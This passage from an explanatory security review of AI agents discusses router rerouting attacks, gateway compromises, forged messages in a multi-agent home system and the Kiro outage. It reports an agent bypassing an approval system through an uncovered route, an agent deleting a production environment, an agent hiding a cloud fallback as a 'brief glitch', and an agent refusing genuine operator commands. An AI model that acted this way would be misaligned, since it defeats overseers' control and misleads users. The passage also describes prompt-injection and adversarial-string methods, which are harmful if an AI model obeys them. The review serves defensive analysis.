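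Requiring human approval lets a person review the agent's diagnosis before the repair, but it delays the repair. Suppose an agent finds a fault in four minutes and can repair it in one. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up, read the diagnosis and approve the repair, the outage lasts 25 minutes instead of five. Mehta argues that people are still running the system, "one click at a time", if they must approve every meaningful action.

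The engineer may also approve the wrong repair, because AIOpsDoom proposes repairs that look normal and the agent's own account may be the only evidence the engineer has. None of these studies tested how often people would approve the attacker's repair.

Approval can also fail because the agent bypasses it. In another incident at Microsoft, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent relied on a similar past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown through a route that the approval system did not cover. Microsoft has since moved its controls outside the environment where the agent runs commands, so the agent cannot inspect or change them.

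Microsoft is also building a separate guard that would let low-risk repairs proceed without approval. It would score each action by what it does, which system it affects, and whether the evidence is current and confirmed by other sources. This could recover much of the lost speed, because engineers would no longer have to approve actions such as restarting a test machine. But AIOpsDoom can leave the same false explanation in dozens of fresh log entries, so the guard would need to confirm a diagnosis with evidence that outsiders cannot write, such as the server's actual configuration.

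## Routers that choose between local and cloud language models

An operations agent normally sends everything it reads to one language model. Many other applications use a router, which picks a model for each query. When the models run in different places, such as a small model on a laptop and a large one in a data centre, the router also decides where the query is processed. Operators use routers mainly to save money, and most published attacks on routers aim to raise costs. But if the smaller model runs on the user's own machine, an attacker who can change the router's choice may also be able to get private text sent to the cloud.

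### Scores and thresholds

A typical router is a small classifier that reads a query x and calculates a score S(x), which estimates how much the query needs the stronger model. It then compares the score with a threshold τ:

use the stronger model if S(x) ≥ τ, otherwise use the weaker one

The operator runs sample queries through the classifier and sets the threshold τ so that the desired share goes to the stronger model. The sample has to resemble the real queries. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found that a threshold based on ordinary chat sent about 98% of exam and mathematics questions to the stronger model.

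Suppose a query costs 0.1 cents on a local model and 2 cents in the cloud, and an application receives 10,000 queries a day. Sending them all to the cloud costs $200 a day. If the router sends only 20% to the cloud, the daily bill falls to $48. An attacker who moved every query to the cloud would raise that bill to $200, more than four times the normal amount. If the router normally sent half the queries to the cloud, the bill would be $105, and the same attack would nearly double it.

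### Text that raises the score

Shafran and colleagues searched for a short string that would raise the router's score for any query placed after it. They started with a row of identical tokens, the word fragments that language models read. At each step, they picked a random position, tried 32 random replacements and kept the version with the highest score. They scored the string without a query attached, so an attacker can reuse it with different queries. A customer might use such a string to get a better model at the cheaper model's price, or to run up the application's costs.

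They tested four open-source routers from a project called RouteLLM. One compares each query with past ones, and another uses matrix factorisation, a method common in recommendation systems. The third builds on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the fourth is a larger language model trained to rate each query's difficulty. The thresholds were meant to send about half the queries to the stronger model.

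The added string sent the stronger model 73% to 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weaker one, depending on the router and the type of question. It never moved a query from the stronger model to the weaker one. These attackers could read the router's scores. When they instead used a different router to tailor a string to each query, their success rate ranged from 11% to 100%.

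The extra text did not noticeably harm the answers. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. But the stronger model's reported accuracy was only 57%, so rerouting cannot explain the whole gain. On the other two question sets, the models were closer in ability and the scores changed little.

In late 2024, the researchers tried 40 of these strings on three commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions.

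| Service | Normally sent to the stronger model | Other queries moved to it | Cost of the 72 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | Rose from $0.13 to $0.21–$0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All with nine strings, none with the other 31 | Rose from $0.03 to $0.25 with those nine |

OpenRouter had the largest increase because it normally sent so few queries to the expensive model. NotDiamond already sent all but about 13 queries there, and a typical attack string moved two or three of those. These increases assume that the attacker alters every query. A customer of a large application can alter only their own queries, so the effect on the application's bill would depend on how many they could send.

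#### Filters that attackers can evade

The strings look like gibberish, so one defence is to filter queries by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. In one test, the filter caught 97% of altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed their search to favour strings with ordinary perplexity. The same filter caught none of the queries altered with the new strings, which still moved 51% to 100% of queries across their tests of the four open-source routers.

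Asking another language model to inspect or rephrase each query might work better, but it would offset some of the savings from routing. An operator could also look for customers whose queries go to the stronger model unusually often, but some of those customers would have hard questions, and an attacker could spread queries over many accounts.

### RerouteGuard and three kinds of attacker

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, attacked the same four routers with three aims: higher costs, worse answers and weaker safeguards. The stronger model was GPT-4o, which they reached through OpenAI's service, and the weaker one was Mixtral 8x7B, which ran on their own computer. They considered three levels of knowledge:

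- **White-box:** The attacker knows the router's internal workings and uses its gradients to find effective text.
- **Gray-box:** The attacker sees only the router's scores and uses the search method described above.
- **Box-free:** The attacker has no access to the router and asks a language model to write readable text that imitates complex or simple queries.

The box-free attacker knew more than the name suggests, because Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers to select the example queries.

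| Aim | Test queries | Gray-box success | Box-free success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | School mathematics | 86% to 99% | 41% to 90% |
| Worse answers | School mathematics | 10% to 95% | 18% to 77% |
| Weaker safeguards | Harmful requests | 9% to 92% | 10% to 63% |

The white-box attack worked directly on only one router, where it moved 69% of mathematics questions to the stronger model but fewer than 10% of queries to the weaker one. Moving queries to the weaker model is generally harder, probably because extra text makes a query look more complex. On the matrix factorisation router, however, the gray-box attack moved 92% of harmful requests to the weaker model, and the share that received a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%.

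The attacker in this study intercepts other people's queries and adds text meant to raise costs or worsen answers. This requires far more access than an ordinary account gives.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, also called RerouteGuard, checks queries before they reach the router. It pairs each new query with four normal ones, and a neural network predicts whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind. If most pairs don't match, the detector blocks the new query. It was 99% to 100% accurate on test sets that were half attacks and half normal queries. Each check took 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers.

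Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one part of their paper and below 4% in another. If ten of 10,000 queries were attacks, a 2.5% rate would produce about 250 false alarms. The detector was 96% accurate on genuinely complex queries, so it would block about 4% of the queries that most need the stronger model.

The detector was also trained on the same three attack methods used to test it. Attackers who adapted their text to evade it never succeeded when they could see only scores, but those with access to gradients still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time.

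### Harmful requests sent to the weaker model

Some routers weaken safeguards, even when nobody attacks them, by sending harmful requests to a weaker model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave harmful requests to three of the RouteLLM routers, which sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to the stronger model. Amazon's commercial router for Anthropic models sent 10%, while its router for Meta models sent 69%.

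The choice of model mattered because Mistral-7B, the weaker model in the open-source tests, complied with every type of harmful request. GPT-4o refused the plain requests but complied with 60% of those rewritten to be persuasive.

The routers' choices seemed to depend more on a query's subject than on its difficulty. They sent nearly all simple coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, although the weaker model could answer them equally well. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematics or coding keywords to other queries, such as writing tasks, the routing decision changed 98% of the time. An attacker may therefore not need to search long for text that changes the routing.

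Plain instructions are less reliable. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, telling the router to treat a query as complex did not work well, perhaps because a classifier does not follow instructions. But Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the security company Adversa AI that asking for a quick reply made the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 choose a less secure model, which then answered a harmful query.

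### When rerouting sends private text off a device

If the weaker model runs on the user's device and the stronger one runs in the cloud, an attacker who moves a query to the stronger model also sends it off the device. Some attackers gain nothing from this, because a customer who alters their own query exposes only their own data, and someone who can intercept a query can already read it.

The more worrying attacker can add text to a query without seeing the rest of it. For example, an attacker could hide a string that raises the router's score in a web page, and a user might then ask a local assistant to compare that page with their medical notes. If the string caused the router to choose the cloud model, the notes would go to the cloud too. The attacker would still need a way to read them there, which a curious server operator would have.

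No published experiment appears to have tested this attack. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, queries moved to GPT-4o left the local machine, but they were benchmark questions, and the researchers measured cost rather than privacy. GateDrain made a device send nearly all its images to the cloud, but that study measured delay.

Private text can also reach the cloud without an attack. Kassem and colleagues tested a router on 200 prompts containing personal data and saw no privacy concern because the split between models looked balanced to them. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, points out that Kassem and colleagues' chart shows the router sent 146 of the prompts, including 33 of the 50 about healthcare, to the stronger model, GPT-4o, which is a cloud service.

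An operator could rule out the cloud for private text before the router calculates a score, much as Kubernetes filters machines before ranking them. Text added to a prompt could then raise the score without changing the route, although it might still make the privacy check misclassify the prompt. The rule would also need to cover cases where the router silently switches to a cloud model because the local one fails, and it could make an exception for attested servers.

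### PRISM and routing by sensitivity

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a router that considers how sensitive a prompt is. Software on the user's device looks for items such as names, places and account numbers, and adds up a risk score based on their types. It also checks for first-person words and people's names. For example, "Tokyo" needs protection in a prompt about the user's own travel plans, but not in a question about which country the city is in.

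A small classifier chooses one of three routes. Low-risk prompts go to the cloud unchanged, and the most sensitive stay on the device. For prompts in between, the device replaces sensitive items before sending the prompt to the cloud. The cloud model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and a small local model uses the original prompt to turn the outline into a full answer.

The replacement uses randomised response, as in the earlier offloading example, but with K possible values instead of two. The device keeps the true one with probability

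p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ten possible values, it keeps the true one 23% of the time at ε = 1 and 69% of the time at ε = 3. PRISM does this first for the item's category and then for its value, dividing a total ε between the two steps.

For highly sensitive items, PRISM gives most of this ε to the category. A larger ε means less noise, so this weakens the category's protection, although Zhan and colleagues say it strengthens it. A name is more likely to remain a name, but which name appears is almost random. That may be the better design, since the specific name is usually what needs hiding.

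They tested the method on 160 partly synthetic prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, using a laptop graphics processor and cloud models. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Time | Energy used by the device | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 5.13 s | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.92 s | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Device only | 17.84 s | 1,574 J | 5.09 |
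| Noise on sensitive items only | 21.22 s | 1,771 J | 5.94 |
| Noise on the whole prompt | 20.56 s | 1,708 J | 5.72 |

PRISM was much faster than the other private methods, partly because it sends harmless prompts straight to the cloud. A quarter of the test prompts were general questions chosen as non-sensitive, so the advantage would shrink for someone who asked mostly about their health. GPT-4o also generated some of the cloud text that it then helped grade.

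The main tests did not include an attacker trying to recover private details. PRISM's guarantee covers only the items it detects. In the paper's example, two records with the owner's name removed can still identify the same person if both mention a black dog. Software that looks for names and account numbers would probably not remove the mention of the dog.

Adding text should not easily lower PRISM's risk score, because each detected item can only raise it. An attacker might have to stop the software from recognising an item, or exploit the classifier that chooses the route. Zhan and colleagues do not report testing either attack.

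Collaborative decoding splits the work more finely, with a local model and a cloud model choosing each word together. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) found that the probabilities and words the models exchange can reveal private text that never left the device.

#### What routing records reveal

Routing decisions can also reveal what a user asks about. Chen ran 1.7 million real chatbot requests through routers and analysed only the decisions and the length of each request. A RouteLLM router sent medical requests to the stronger model 31 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of the same length. Given one user who often asked medical questions and one who never did, an observer could tell which was which about 71% of the time after 20 decisions.

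The medical result is tentative because a language model labelled the requests, and only about 70% of those it marked as medical passed a check. But the observer needs little access, because at least six of the 11 systems Chen examined can record who made each request and which model they used or requested, even when the operator has turned off text storage.

Chen's most successful defence sends the same share of queries on each topic to the stronger model, among queries of the same length. With accurate topic labels, this removed the difference on real traffic and lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 percentage points. The defence does not suit PRISM, which has to route sensitive prompts differently to protect them. Someone with a log of PRISM's routes could therefore tell which prompts it classified as sensitive.

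### Attacks on model gateways

Routers often run inside a gateway, which passes requests from an organisation's applications to several model providers. The gateway needs an access key for each provider, so an attacker who breaks into it may get all the keys.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of a break-in at a live, internet-facing gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Microsoft believes with high confidence that the attacker got in through the gateway, in a way consistent with a known combination of two flaws. One lets a logged-in user run commands, and the other can let an outsider get past the login check.

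The attacker first took credentials from the running gateway, including provider keys, the gateway's master key and the password details for its database. They then used the database password details to copy model settings and the keys that the gateway issues to its users. The attacker also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, removed rival miners and left a way to return.

The attacker apparently wanted credentials and free computing power, and Microsoft does not report that they changed any routes or read any prompts. But someone who controls a gateway could send every query to a server of their choice without manipulating the classifier.

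Microsoft advises operators to:

- install security updates, require a login everywhere and keep management pages off the public internet;
- give each team its own key with a spending limit, and keep provider keys in a dedicated secret store;
- restrict what the gateway can do in its database;
- block outgoing connections except to approved services;
- replace any keys that an attacker may have seen.

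Spending limits would also cap the damage from a rerouting attack that raises costs. The limit on outgoing connections would not stop a manipulated router from sending private text to an approved model provider.

The security company Wiz ran decoy systems for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and similar software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. Assured (2026) describes malicious releases of LiteLLM that stole credentials, tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a lasting backdoor. Operators therefore need to check where updates come from as well as install them promptly.

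## A home run by agents on local devices

A household might run its agents on machines at home, hoping to avoid sending private data to a cloud provider. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, which they also used every day. Three language-model agents ran on a desktop computer, a phone and a small gateway computer, and controlled real lights, switches and sensors. The evidence comes from only one household.

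### One broker for every command

The desktop agent coordinates the other two. All three run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents on personal hardware. They communicate through MQTT, a messaging protocol common among connected devices. A program publishes each message under a topic, such as one agent's inbox, and a central program called the broker delivers it to every program subscribed to that topic.

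To switch on a light, an agent publishes a command to the broker, which runs on the desktop computer. The broker passes the command to the gateway, which calls Home Assistant, a home-automation program that operates the light and confirms its new state. Each message contains the sender's name, the time, the type of message, a number that links replies to requests, and the content. An encrypted private network connects the three computers, and the broker is not reachable from the public internet.

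The agents use MQTT because the household's devices already used it. OASIS, which publishes the MQTT standard, describes the protocol as lightweight and easy to implement. The standard's security chapter, reproduced in Solace's *Security (non-normative)*, leaves the choice of login and permission checks to whoever builds the system.

Zhan and colleagues compare three designs:

- **Cloud-hosted:** The agents run in a data centre and control the devices over the internet, so sensor readings and commands all leave the home.
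- **Local:** Several agents run at home and coordinate through a local broker, without needing the cloud in normal operation.
- **Hybrid:** Agents at home handle quick actions, while cloud models do the harder reasoning. This design can have the weaknesses of the other two.

The researchers built one system and call it local, but by the paper's own definitions it is a hybrid. The models they list for the three agents, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all run in their makers' data centres, and the paper describes model queries crossing the internet.

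### Forged messages and lost trust

Zhan and colleagues first checked 100 ordinary commands and found that each had a complete record of the sender, time and action. They then published four kinds of message that a secure system should reject, and the broker accepted all of them: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an earlier command, and a command sent directly to a safety-critical topic. Because the sender's name is only text that the sender fills in, a complete record can still list the wrong sender.

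This test shows which messages the broker delivers, but not how often devices act on them. An agent that receives a forged message can still reject it. A command published directly to a topic that controls a device is more dangerous, because it may bypass the agents.

An attacker would first have to get onto the private network, for example with a stolen phone or a malicious program on one of the three computers. Some homes are easier to reach. Ghazi Asgar and Reddy found that 2.91% of home-automation devices using MQTT were exposed.

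A live service had a similar weakness in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller when DJI's servers gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could have watched live camera feeds, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI's MQTT broker did not restrict which topics a logged-in customer could read. Zhan and colleagues describe this as a case of compromised credentials, but Azdoufal used the valid token from his own vacuum. The broker was in the cloud, so moving agents between home and cloud would not by itself fix the weakness.

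After the forgery tests, the desktop agent unexpectedly began to treat everything from the broker as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator, who had to confirm them through the chat service Telegram. An attacker could therefore lock out an owner by sending obvious forgeries, without taking control of anything. The agent reacted this way once, when running Claude Opus 4.6, the model that detected the most attacks in *LogJack*. A model less likely to reject messages might have kept working but obeyed the forgeries.

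Another problem arose without any attack. The agents had no shared files, so they copied whole task descriptions into their messages, and within minutes the copies no longer matched. One agent took part in an experiment through the broker while its Telegram session had no record of it. An attacker could exploit this confusion by circulating an altered copy. The researchers added a shared store based on Git, a version-control system that records changes and flags conflicts. But Git also accepts any author name on unsigned changes, so a rogue agent could still make changes under another agent's name.

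### Signatures, replay checks and topic permissions

Zhan and colleagues recommend signed messages, protection against replays, and topic permissions, but did not build or test any of them. One way to sign a message is to attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key:

code = HMAC(key, sender, topic, time, counter, command)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a message and a secret key, and nobody can feasibly produce the code without the key. The gateway recomputes the code and discards the message if the two don't match. If all three agents shared one key, a rogue agent could still imitate the others, so each agent needs its own key, and the gateway has to check that the key belongs to the named sender.

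The counter prevents replays. If the last command accepted from the phone was number 41, the gateway rejects another copy of 41 and accepts 42. A time limit helps protect against an attacker who intercepts command 42 before it arrives and delivers it an hour later.

Signatures would also make it easier to recover after the desktop agent loses trust in the channel. The agent could ignore messages with bad signatures and keep obeying valid ones, instead of rejecting every message. An attacker who can publish freely could still flood the broker, and signatures do not help against someone who has stolen the phone and its key.

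Topic permissions, a standard feature of the common MQTT broker Mosquitto, limit which topics each program can publish to or read. In an example from Mosquitto's manual, each user can publish sensor data only under a topic that contains their own username. A household could similarly let the phone write to the desktop agent's inbox but not to the topic that controls a door lock. Topic permissions would have stopped Azdoufal from reading other customers' messages.

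An MQTT client can leave a "will", a message for the broker to publish if the client disconnects unexpectedly. Jia (2019), in *Security Suggestions on MQTT Authorization*, pointed out that the broker may publish this message even after the client has lost permission to publish. A stolen phone might therefore still send a final command after its owner has withdrawn its permissions.

### What "zero egress" covered

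Zhan and colleagues recorded all network traffic on the gateway for ten minutes to measure how much data left the home. In that time the system published 50 messages, read sensors 200 times and sent 30 light commands, and none of these 280 operations sent data outside the home. By comparison, ten calls to OpenAI's cloud service sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses.

The zero applies to the operation of devices, and the recording could not have captured everything that the agents sent.

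| Traffic | Leaves the home? | Visible in the gateway recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and light commands | No | Yes |
| Model queries from the gateway's agent | Yes | Yes, but apparently there were none |
| Model queries from the desktop and phone | Yes | No |
| Messages copied to Telegram for human monitoring | Yes | Only if the gateway sends them |

The last row matters because the system copies every message between agents to a monitoring topic, which people follow through Telegram. This gives the household a record of what its agents are doing but also sends that record to an outside company.

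The cloud and local figures measure different work, which is a bigger problem than the unequal counts of 280 operations and ten. The cloud figure covers a model's reasoning, while the local figure covers reading sensors and switching lights. A home agent that relies on a cloud model needs both. At about 6,500 bytes per call, one model call for each of the 30 light commands would have sent around 195 kB out of the home. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the workloads do not match.

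They also report that a single device action took about 805 bytes locally and 3,244 bytes through the cloud. But the local bytes never left the private network, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how much privacy improves.

The system still offers some privacy. A cloud-hosted controller would have received all 200 sensor readings, whereas in this home a model provider receives only what an agent includes in a query.

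### A silent switch to the cloud

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could send data to a new destination unnoticed. They gave the phone's agent 109 kB of sensor data, which they say exceeded its local model's capacity. The model returned an error, and OpenClaw automatically sent the work to the next model on its list, which was run by Anthropic.

The user was not told about the switch, and the agent mentioned only a "brief glitch". The messages on the broker looked the same as usual. The researchers could see the switch only by recording network traffic, in which they found ten lookups of Anthropic's address, up from none. Traffic to and from the phone rose from 190 packets to 434. The researchers do not report how many bytes reached Anthropic. A model query usually includes earlier conversation as well as the new input, so more than the sensor data may have left the home.

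The paper does not make clear which model was running on the phone. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hosted model that should easily handle 109 kB. At roughly four characters per token, the input is about 27,000 tokens, or more if the data is mostly numbers. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends room for at least 32,000 tokens when running OpenClaw with a local model, and the framework's instructions take up part of that. The input could therefore have been too long for a small local model. If the phone was using Gemini, the data was already leaving the home, and the fallback sent it to a second company.

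The cause of the error is uncertain too. The model returned code 499, which Zhan and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had run out of resources. OpenClaw's *Model failover* classifies the same code as a time-out. Under its rules, OpenClaw can switch to another model after a time-out, but when an input is too long, it should shorten the conversation and try again instead of switching. These are the current rules and may differ from those in the version tested.

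An attacker who can send a large input might be able to force such a switch, but they would still need a way to read the data at the provider, just as they would after deliberately steering a router. The switch can also happen during an ordinary fault, and a household that has promised to keep a visitor's or patient's data at home would then break that promise without knowing it.

OpenClaw now posts a notice when an agent switches models, except in group chats and channels, and records each switch in its logs. The notice helps the owner find out what happened, but it cannot bring back data that has already left the home. An owner can prevent the switch by giving the agent an empty list of fallback models, but data will still leave the home unless the main model is also local.

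OpenClaw's *Local models* calls local-only operation the strongest option for privacy, but its setup instructions recommend keeping hosted models available as fallbacks. Software faults can also undermine an owner's choice to run models only locally. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.8.1 list a fix for an unwanted cloud fallback after an interrupted run.

A better rule would depend on how sensitive the data is. The agent could use a cloud model for a recipe, but stop or process the input in smaller pieces when the input contains camera images or motion records. The agent would then sometimes fail at a task that a cloud model could have completed. For less sensitive data, a permanent record of which models the agent chose may be enough. Bernstein's *Provider availability policy*, from another agent tool, describes recording every choice of model in a log with cryptographically linked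 entries, which makes later tampering easier to detect.

### Gaps in the record

In 150 trials with a light, the average time from command to confirmed action was about 117 milliseconds. The command took 36 ms to reach the broker, and Home Assistant took 29 ms to check the light's state, 28 ms to switch it and 24 ms to confirm the change. The total was 152 ms or less in 95% of trials.

Zhan and colleagues argue that this is fast enough for a safety monitor to stop a door lock, which takes about 500 ms to move, or a motorised valve, which takes one to two seconds. It is too slow for a solid-state switch, which acts in under 5 ms. They did not build a monitor, and the home had no smart lock.

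In theory, a monitor could reverse the command in time. If it noticed the command after 117 ms and the reversal took about another 93 ms to reach the device and take effect, the monitor would have roughly 290 ms to decide. A fixed rule could decide in that time, but a language model probably could not. *EdgeCitadel* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) reports that each agent in a later version of the system takes one to five seconds to think. Having the gateway check a risky command before carrying it out would be safer than having a monitor try to reverse it.

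The record has a much longer gap when the phone changes networks. After the researchers switched off its Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a USB link, including 33.6 seconds to restore the network connection. In a separate test of the messaging software, reconnecting to the broker took 9 ms on average, so a faster broker would barely shorten the gap. The 35.7-second figure appears to come from a single run, and a switch from Wi-Fi to a mobile network might take more or less time.

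During the gap, the phone's agent cannot receive commands or send its records. Zhan and colleagues warn that an attacker who disrupts the network could exploit this blind spot. The risk is limited because the phone also needs the broker to operate the household's lights and switches. While disconnected, it can take unrecorded actions only on the phone itself or through some other route. A command sent just before the phone lost contact would still reach the broker, though the phone's own record of it might arrive late.

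EdgeCitadel stores messages and delivers them when an agent reconnects. In one test it saved all 50 messages, although that test ran on a single computer. Storing messages can fill gaps in the record, but commands that are delivered late can be dangerous. An instruction to unlock the door for a visitor could arrive after the visitor has left, so stored commands need an expiry time.

Another precaution is to delay risky actions while the network is unstable. An agent could wait until the broker confirms that it has recorded a command before unlocking a door. But if every action had to wait, someone who jammed the Wi-Fi could stop the agent from closing a water valve during a leak. The rule therefore has to specify which action is safer for each device, since unlocking a door can usually wait but shutting off water often cannot.

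### Architecture and model safeguards

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a system's architecture affects its security more than any safeguard in the model or its instructions. They compare a cloud agent with excellent safeguards that sends data out to a local agent with no safeguards that sends nothing. This comparison favours architecture because it measures only where data goes, and safeguards against harmful instructions are not designed to change that.

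The experiments could not settle the question because they covered one home system with a fixed set of models and excluded prompt injection, the attack for which the choice of model matters most. A fair test would run strong and weak models in both local and cloud designs, attack all four combinations in the same ways, and count both the data lost and the harmful actions taken.

Existing results suggest that the choice of model would make a large difference. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone may have been higher. The models in *LogJack* also differed widely, though they all had the same tools.

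Signed messages would not stop these attacks, because a misled agent would sign the harmful command with its own valid key. Other parts of the architecture can limit the damage. EdgeCitadel, for example, lets a request pass through at most five agents and checks the first 200 characters of each message for loops. An agent that rewords the request can evade the loop check but not the five-agent limit. Neither measure prevents the first agent from doing something harmful itself.

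For some attacks, architecture matters more than the model. If a forged command goes straight to a device's topic, no agent reads it, so even the best model cannot refuse it. The model matters more when an agent that has permission to unlock the door reads a malicious web page. If the system lets the agent use that permission freely, the household depends on the model's judgement.

Running the model itself at home can improve privacy but make the agent easier to mislead. Most households can run only fairly small models, and OpenClaw warns that these are much easier to manipulate than the best hosted ones. Local models also lack the safety filters that hosted providers add. OpenClaw advises anyone who must use a small model to give it read-only tools and strictly limit what it can reach, but an agent with only read-only tools cannot control lights or other devices.

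## The AWS Cost Explorer outage and limits on what agents may do

An agent that controls servers or devices needs permission to change them, and it can do damage with that permission even if nobody attacks it. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's AI agents had caused the failure, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The public evidence consists of accounts from unnamed employees and a statement from Amazon.

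### Two accounts of the outage

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to The Decoder, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and software the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro normally needs a person's approval, as Hart (2026) notes in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

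Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company had also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. A blog post collected by the AI Incident Database says that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, but Amazon's statement does not mention this.

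| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A cost service in part of mainland China | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| How long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | A person's error in setting up access |
| Other incidents | At least one more, involving the agent Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

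Both sides agree that one service, AWS Cost Explorer, failed in December. In its statement, Amazon disputes that AI was the cause but does not deny that Kiro was in use or that it deleted the environment. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also disputes the word "outage". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) presents both accounts without endorsing either.

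The two explanations are compatible. If Kiro's role had been narrower, its attempt to delete the environment would have failed. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, people might not have noticed the excess permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might not have chosen to.

If the Financial Times' account is right, the agent could change a production system without any check on its decision, which is a security problem whatever the reason for the decision. If an attacker had planted a line in a support ticket or a code comment saying that the environment was beyond repair, an agent that acted on it would have had the same permissions, and the attacker would not have needed a password. An attacker could also have picked a more important service. Nothing published suggests that outsiders could influence what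 Kiro read that day, so the outage indicates how much damage a misled agent could do, but not how likely an attack was.

### Permissions that come with the machine

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. A common violation is ambient authority, the permissions a program holds merely because of where it runs. For example, a company might store a database password in a server's settings for one program to use. Other programs running under the same account, including any command an agent starts, can usually read the password too, so the agent can have access to the database without anyone having decided to grant it.

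Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent by four parts:

A = (M, T, E, P)

M is the language model, T is its tools, E is the environment in which it runs, and P is the permissions available to it. The danger comes from permissions in P that the task does not need. Replacing M with a better model may make misuse rarer, but it leaves P unchanged.

Goel, who works at Microsoft, gives three scenarios in which every piece of software works as designed:

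- **A coding agent with a command line:** An attacker hides instructions in a project's documentation. The agent follows them, and its commands send the credentials stored in its environment to the attacker.
- **An agent that can start a deployment pipeline:** The agent runs in a restricted container, but the pipeline that tests and releases software holds production credentials. Comments in a proposed code change can lead the agent to release software without the usual approval.
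- **A company-wide assistant:** The agent uses the company's credentials, so employees can ask it for files that they could not open themselves. Someone who steals one employee's account gets the same reach.

He also ran a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run commands, contact websites and start a pipeline. He ran each of four tests ten times without a defence and ten times with one.

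| Unsafe behaviour | Defence | Unsafe runs, without and with defence | Completed tasks, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the command line when file tools were enough | Allow only listed tools | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 |
| Following instructions planted in a file | Filter the text | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
| Reading secrets from the environment | Remove the secrets | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |
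| Running a pipeline script that sent secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |

Two of the zero results are almost guaranteed by the defences, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have or leak a secret that is not there. The more useful finding is that these limits interfered little with the agent's work. Restricting the tools reduced completed tasks by one in ten, and removing the secrets added 23 seconds. Text filtering still let more than half of the attacks succeed, and it added about 54 minutes because the agent kept retrying to get around the missing content.

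Ten runs are too few to establish that a defence is reliable. A policy check that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. Goel describes the experiment as an illustration and does not apply its rates to production systems.

### Excessive permissions in Kubernetes operators

A Kubernetes operator is a program that runs inside a cluster and handles routine work for one application, such as installation, backups and repairs. Its permissions come from a service account, which is an identity for software.

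*Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) explains that these programs usually receive substantial permissions across namespaces, the divisions that keep teams or customers apart within a cluster. Someone confined to one namespace can send the operator a forged request that refers to another namespace, and the operator may carry it out with its own, wider permissions.

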